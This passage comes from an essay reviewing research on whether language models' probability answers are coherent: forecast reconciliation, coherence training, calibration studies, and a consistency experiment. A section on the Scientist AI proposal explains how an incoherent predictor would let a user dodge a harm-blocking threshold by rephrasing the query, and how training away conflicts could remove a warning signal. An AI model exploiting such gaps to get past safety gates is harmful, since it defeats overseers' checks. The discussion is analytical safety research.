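The repaired odds are therefore the geometric mean of the odds that the two answers imply. If the model gives 50% to P and 60% to "not P", the repaired forecasts are about 45% and 55%. If it gives 89% to P and 1% to "not P", the two answers imply 89% and 99% for P, and the repaired forecast is about 97%. A simple average would be 94%. The repaired forecast is higher because this method treats the gap between 97% and 99% as about equal to the gap between 89% and 97%.

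The program made forecasts more consistent on the checks it used for the repairs, but not on other checks. It did not make the forecasts more accurate. One likely reason is that each repair enforces only one rule. For example, making "A wins" and "A does not win" add up to 100% does not change the probability of "A wins and turnout rises". If the original answers had been noisy reports of one coherent forecast, repairs on some questions might have helped with others.

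A more general method is to replace all the answers with the nearest coherent set. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give an example that shows the difficulty. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote, and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Anyone who wins by 5% also wins by 1%, so the 5% margin can't be more likely. The nearest coherent pair minimises

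(p₁ − 0.40)² + (p₂ − 0.50)², subject to p₂ ≤ p₁.

The solution is to set both probabilities to their average, 0.45. Whether this helps depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows. The table shows two possibilities.

| True probabilities (1%, 5%) | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.40 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.020 | 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.005 |
| 0.40, 0.30 | 0 + 0.04 = 0.040 | 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.025 |

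The total error falls in both cases, as the theorem of Predd and colleagues guarantees. But if the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the forecast for the 1% margin was already right, and the repair made it worse. The repaired pair also implies that the candidate has no chance of winning by between 1% and 5%, which is coherent but hard to believe. The calculation uses no information about the election, so it can't show which forecast to trust or how far apart the two should be.

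### Using the reasoning behind the forecasts

Yuan and colleagues get this information from the reasoning a model writes with each forecast. One forecast may have relied on the candidate's support within the party and the other on opinion polls, in which case a combined forecast should use both.

For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes the opposite question, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of questions in which each event implies the next. GPT-5.1 searches the web and answers each question separately, with reasons for and against. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads all the questions, forecasts and reasons in the group, and gives a new first-token probability for each question. The researchers trained this smaller model to minimise

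0.33 × forecasting error + 0.34 × distance from the original forecasts + 0.33 × inconsistency.

They tested the method on 1,587 questions released after both models. The table shows the percentage change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts for the full method, simpler methods, and versions with one part removed. Negative numbers are improvements. "Totals" refers to probabilities that should add up to 1, and "order" refers to events that imply one another.

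| Method | Brier score | Errors in totals | Errors in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No inconsistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| No reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Simple average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
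| GPT-5.1 told to satisfy the rules | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain in accuracy but little of the gain in consistency. Removing the inconsistency penalty or the related questions eliminated most of the gain in consistency but little of the gain in accuracy. So the method improves accuracy and consistency mostly through different components. Consistency alone added little accuracy, and GPT-5.1 became less accurate when it made its own forecasts consistent.

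Improving accuracy did more for coherence. Training removed about half of the errors in totals even without a penalty for inconsistency. Andrews cites a similar result from Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that it also did better on Paleka and colleagues' consistency tests. This makes sense because a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would automatically be coherent.

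Yuan and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1's original forecasts were less accurate on the opposite questions, with a Brier score of 0.176 compared with 0.152. An event is as hard to predict as its opposite, so the wording must have made the difference. After reconciliation, the scores fell to 0.141 and 0.138.

The tests covered only the three kinds of relation that the smaller model was trained on. That model is also given the related questions when it answers, much as GPT-OSS-120B was when all the questions were in one prompt. The results show that a forecasting system can be both coherent and accurate, but not that GPT-5.1 had one coherent forecast all along.

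### Training for coherence

Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a penalty during training. As in the tests on share returns, developers would ask the model about many events whose logical relations they know in advance. The questions would include several descriptions of the same event, so that the model is also penalized for sensitivity to wording. Another model could look for questions that expose larger conflicts.

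Andrews reports no experiments but compares the proposal with a broader one by Pres and colleagues (2026). By Andrews's account, Pres and colleagues express many of the qualities developers want in a model as requirements that link its answers to related prompts, and suggest enforcing these requirements as strict constraints or penalties. De Finetti's theorem is a reason to choose the arbitrage profit in particular, because that one number is positive whenever the answers tested are incoherent.

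Dragonevskiy (2026) argues in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that ordinary training on text can't make a model's answers consistent across wordings. Suppose one author asserts a claim, another denies it, and each writes half of the texts about it. The first writes formally 60% of the time, and the second 40% of the time. A perfect text predictor would give the claim a probability of 60% after a formal question and 40% after an informal one. Both are correct predictions of the text, but a user's choice of formal wording is not evidence for the claim. More text of the same kind would not close the gap, so developers have to compare the model's answers across wordings during training.

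Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, to give more consistent answers. The training rewarded correct yes-or-no answers to factual questions and used first-token probabilities to penalise conflicts between a statement and its negation, and between answers to the same question in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. In the first experiment, the median conflict over negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four training runs, the model's answers became consistent but no longer truthful, and its accuracy on simple chains of reasoning fell to chance. In one kind of failure, the model gave everything a probability of one half. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but were unrelated to the facts.

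The next experiment added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on statements whose truth was known. The table compares the average of ten such runs with that of ten runs trained only on factual answers. The first three rows show arbitrage profits, so lower is better.

| Test | Before training | Facts only | Facts, coherence and accurate probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
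| Two question formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Transitivity, without training on it | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

Transitivity here is a rule about comparisons. If one mountain is higher than a second, and the second is higher than a third, then the first is higher than the third. The training did not include this rule, so the improvement is some evidence that coherence spread beyond the training questions. In the first experiment, however, conflicts over "A and B" were no smaller than before training.

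Without the coherence penalty, the penalty for inaccurate probabilities reduced the negation conflict to 0.118 but did not reduce the conflict between formats. The coherence penalty therefore produced the gain across formats and much of the gain on negation.

Dragonevskiy repeated the training with Phi-3.5, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, using negations that began "it is not the case that", then tested it on negations that began "it is false that". The conflict on the new phrase was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for a version trained only on facts. On the phrase used in training, the conflict was below 0.00001, so the model had partly learned the phrase as well as the rule. The results come from one author, have not been peer reviewed, and cover only small models. The new test statements mostly came from the same templates as the training statements, and the experiments did not cover free text.

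### Better calibration without better coherence

A model can also become better calibrated while its answers still contradict each other. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* begins with the extreme case of a model that answers 60% of questions correctly and always reports 60% confidence. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

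The same paper measures a model's confidence in an answer by asking a question 16 times and counting how many replies give that answer. Increasing the number of replies from 4 to 16 reduced the calibration error from 0.436 to 0.339 across six models, but the measured difference between paraphrases grew from 0.438 to 0.508. Asking an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 but left its sensitivity to paraphrase almost unchanged.

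According to the paper's abstract, common ways of reducing calibration error leave violations of the probability rules unchanged, but the detailed results are more mixed. Thinking step by step reduced the Llama model's error on combined events from 0.244 to 0.144. In a comparison that fits the abstract better, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on human preferences was slightly better calibrated than the original, but its error on combined events was 15% larger. All of these Llama models date from 2024.

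The researchers tested a Qwen model on two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. They compared its confidence on the whole question with its confidence once the director had been identified. They argue that confidence should not fall, because only the easier part remains, but it fell in 31% of cases.

However, such a fall can be coherent. Suppose a model is highly confident that a famous person directed the film, which is wrong, and can correctly state where that person was born. If the prompt then names the real director, who is obscure, the model's confidence about the director's birthplace should fall. Chance variation among 16 replies could also reverse the order of two similar confidence levels. The 31% therefore probably overstates how often the model broke a rule of probability.

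When the researchers asked the model to write its confidence as a number, it broke the same rule in only 4.9% of cases. But it rated itself almost certain of nearly everything, which made conflicts unlikely. Its written confidence was also much worse calibrated than the confidence estimated from repeated answers, and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### Why some safety proposals need coherent probabilities

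Some researchers hope to build safer AI systems that estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of their own. Potash describes one proposal, Scientist AI, from the non-profit research organisation LawZero. Its main part, the Predictor, learns to estimate the probability of a statement given the data. Another part, the Explainer, suggests explanations of the data. The system can take a probability directly from the Predictor or combine the Predictor's estimates about the explanations, as in Potash's own test.

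If the Predictor is incoherent, these two routes can lead to different decisions. Suppose a company uses such a system to block any action with more than a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and a user asks it to run an unfamiliar program. The Predictor's direct estimate of the chance of harm is 0.5%. Asked about explanations, it says there is a 10% chance that the program is malicious, in which case harm has a probability of 15%, and otherwise 0.5%. These answers imply

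0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.005 = 0.0195, or about 2%.

The company would allow the program if it relied on the direct estimate and block it if it relied on the combined one, so anyone who wanted the program to run could choose how to ask. The designers of Scientist AI expect that direct estimates may be incoherent, which is partly why they propose averaging over explanations. They would also penalise inconsistencies during training.

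Coherence would not be enough, because a Predictor that greatly underestimated how often malicious programs occur would give the program about a 0.5% probability of being malicious by either route, and would allow it.

In Potash's test, larger conflicts between the routes went with larger errors, so he suggests using conflicts as a warning that an estimate is unreliable. The models he tested had not been specifically trained to make the two routes agree. If developers trained a model to remove the conflicts without making it more accurate, they would also remove the warning.

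### Consistency where nobody knows the answer

Developers usually improve a model by rewarding correct answers, but nobody knows the correct answers to some questions, such as whether insects are conscious. Researchers who disagree about that question can still agree that a model should answer it the same way when it is rephrased, and that the model's probability for "insects are conscious" should be no higher than its probability for "some invertebrates are conscious". If consistency correlated with good judgment, developers could reward consistency on questions whose answers they can't check.

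In a preliminary experiment that a colleague shared on the forum LessWrong, Oesterheld tested how closely the two are related. The experiment used a dataset that measures how well models rate critiques on philosophical and other conceptual subjects. Oesterheld had models reword 398 critiques slightly, approved each rewording by hand, and collected 20 to 40 ratings of each version. The inconsistency score was

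(average rating of the original − average rating of the rewording)² ÷ variance of ratings across the dataset.

Before dividing, Oesterheld subtracted the difference expected by chance with a limited number of ratings. Dividing by the variance prevents a model from doing well just by giving everything nearly the same rating. Oesterheld points out that a model can still improve its score by giving many ratings of 0 and 1, which increases the variance.

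Across 32 models, the more inconsistent ones tended to have worse ratings. The correlation was 0.38 without one extremely inconsistent model and 0.19 with it. Stronger models might also be both more consistent and better rated, without either causing the other.

Oesterheld therefore also compared 116 combinations of prompt and temperature for a single model, GPT-5 Nano, which is closer to what a developer would do when choosing the most consistent version of a model. The correlation between consistency and performance was 0.24, so consistency accounted for only about 6% of the variation in performance. An incomplete test with Claude Haiku 3, an older model, found almost no correlation. These results give some reason to continue the research, but they are too weak to justify using consistency as the main reward. The experiment also didn't train any model to be consistent, and Dragonevskiy's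 failed runs show what a model might learn if it were rewarded mostly for consistency.

### From coherence to belief

Even if developers made a model's answers fully coherent, we could not yet conclude that the answers expressed beliefs. A model that answers 1/3 for every label and 2/3 for every complement is coherent, but its answers do not depend on the texts it judges. A similar failure occurred in Dragonevskiy's runs that ended at one half for everything.

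The dogmatist, who is certain of some unlikely forecast, raises a different problem, because such a person may sincerely hold unreasonable beliefs. The runs that ended with extreme probabilities fall somewhere between these two cases. The model's answers were consistent with each other, but it is unclear whether something in the model functioned as a mistaken belief or the model had just learned to give matching answers.

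One reply is that a model can easily fake coherence on a few questions but not on many. If a share's return can fall into one of four ranges, three probabilities determine the answers to all 14 questions about combinations of ranges. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes, and there are vastly more questions about those combinations. A model can't have memorised a matching answer to each. If it answers a large, unforeseen selection of them coherently in separate conversations, the answers presumably have a common source.

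This is a good argument for a common source, but that source need not be a belief about the subject. A fixed rule can also produce unlimited coherent answers. For example, a model could assign each event a probability, treat all events as independent, and multiply the probabilities whenever a question combines them. Its answers would be coherent for every combination, even though the rule ignores how the events are related. The source could also be a table of figures in the prompt, which the model uses to calculate each answer from scratch.

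The reply also can't require perfect coherence. As Dragonevskiy notes, nobody knows an efficient general method for checking whether an arbitrary set of logically connected probabilities is coherent. Any person or model with many opinions will therefore have some that conflict. The question is whether the model does much better on new questions than a simple rule would.

A test could use the election example. Suppose a model says in separate conversations that A has a 60% chance of winning, and that turnout has a 50% chance of rising if A wins and a 25% chance if A loses. These three numbers determine the answers to other questions. The table gives those answers and what they should become if a new poll raises A's chance to 80% but leaves the 50% and 25% figures unchanged.

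| Question | Before the poll | After the poll |
|---|---|---|
| Will turnout rise? | 40% | 45% |
| Will A win and turnout rise? | 30% | 40% |
| If turnout rises, will A have won? | 75% | 89% |
| Will A win or turnout rise, or both? | 70% | 85% |

A model that always gave the same numbers would fail when the poll arrived. A model that treated the events as independent would multiply 60% by 40% and put the chance of both events at 24% instead of 30%. If a model's answers were close to the table across hundreds of such cases, we could reasonably suppose that they came from a shared estimate of A's chances and how those chances relate to turnout.

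For the result to count, the model should answer each question in a new conversation, without seeing its other answers or having another program correct them. The questions should involve rules, wordings and subjects that any coherence training left out. Researchers should also include subjects on which the model's probabilities are neither all near 0.5 nor all near 0 or 1, since coherence is easy in those two cases.

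Existing results don't come close to this standard. The repairs by Paleka and colleagues did not carry over to new checks, and Yuan and colleagues tested only the relations they had trained on. Dragonevskiy's results on transitivity and on a new phrase for negation are the most encouraging, but they involve simple statements from familiar templates.

Even if coherence training clearly made a model's answers consistent, the result could have two explanations. The training might have taught the model to report an estimate it already had, or given it a shared estimate that it previously lacked. To try to distinguish these, researchers could average the untrained model's answers over many wordings to estimate a probability for each case, then check whether the trained model's answers settle near those values. If they settled elsewhere, and on different values after each training run, the training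 would probably have created the consistency.
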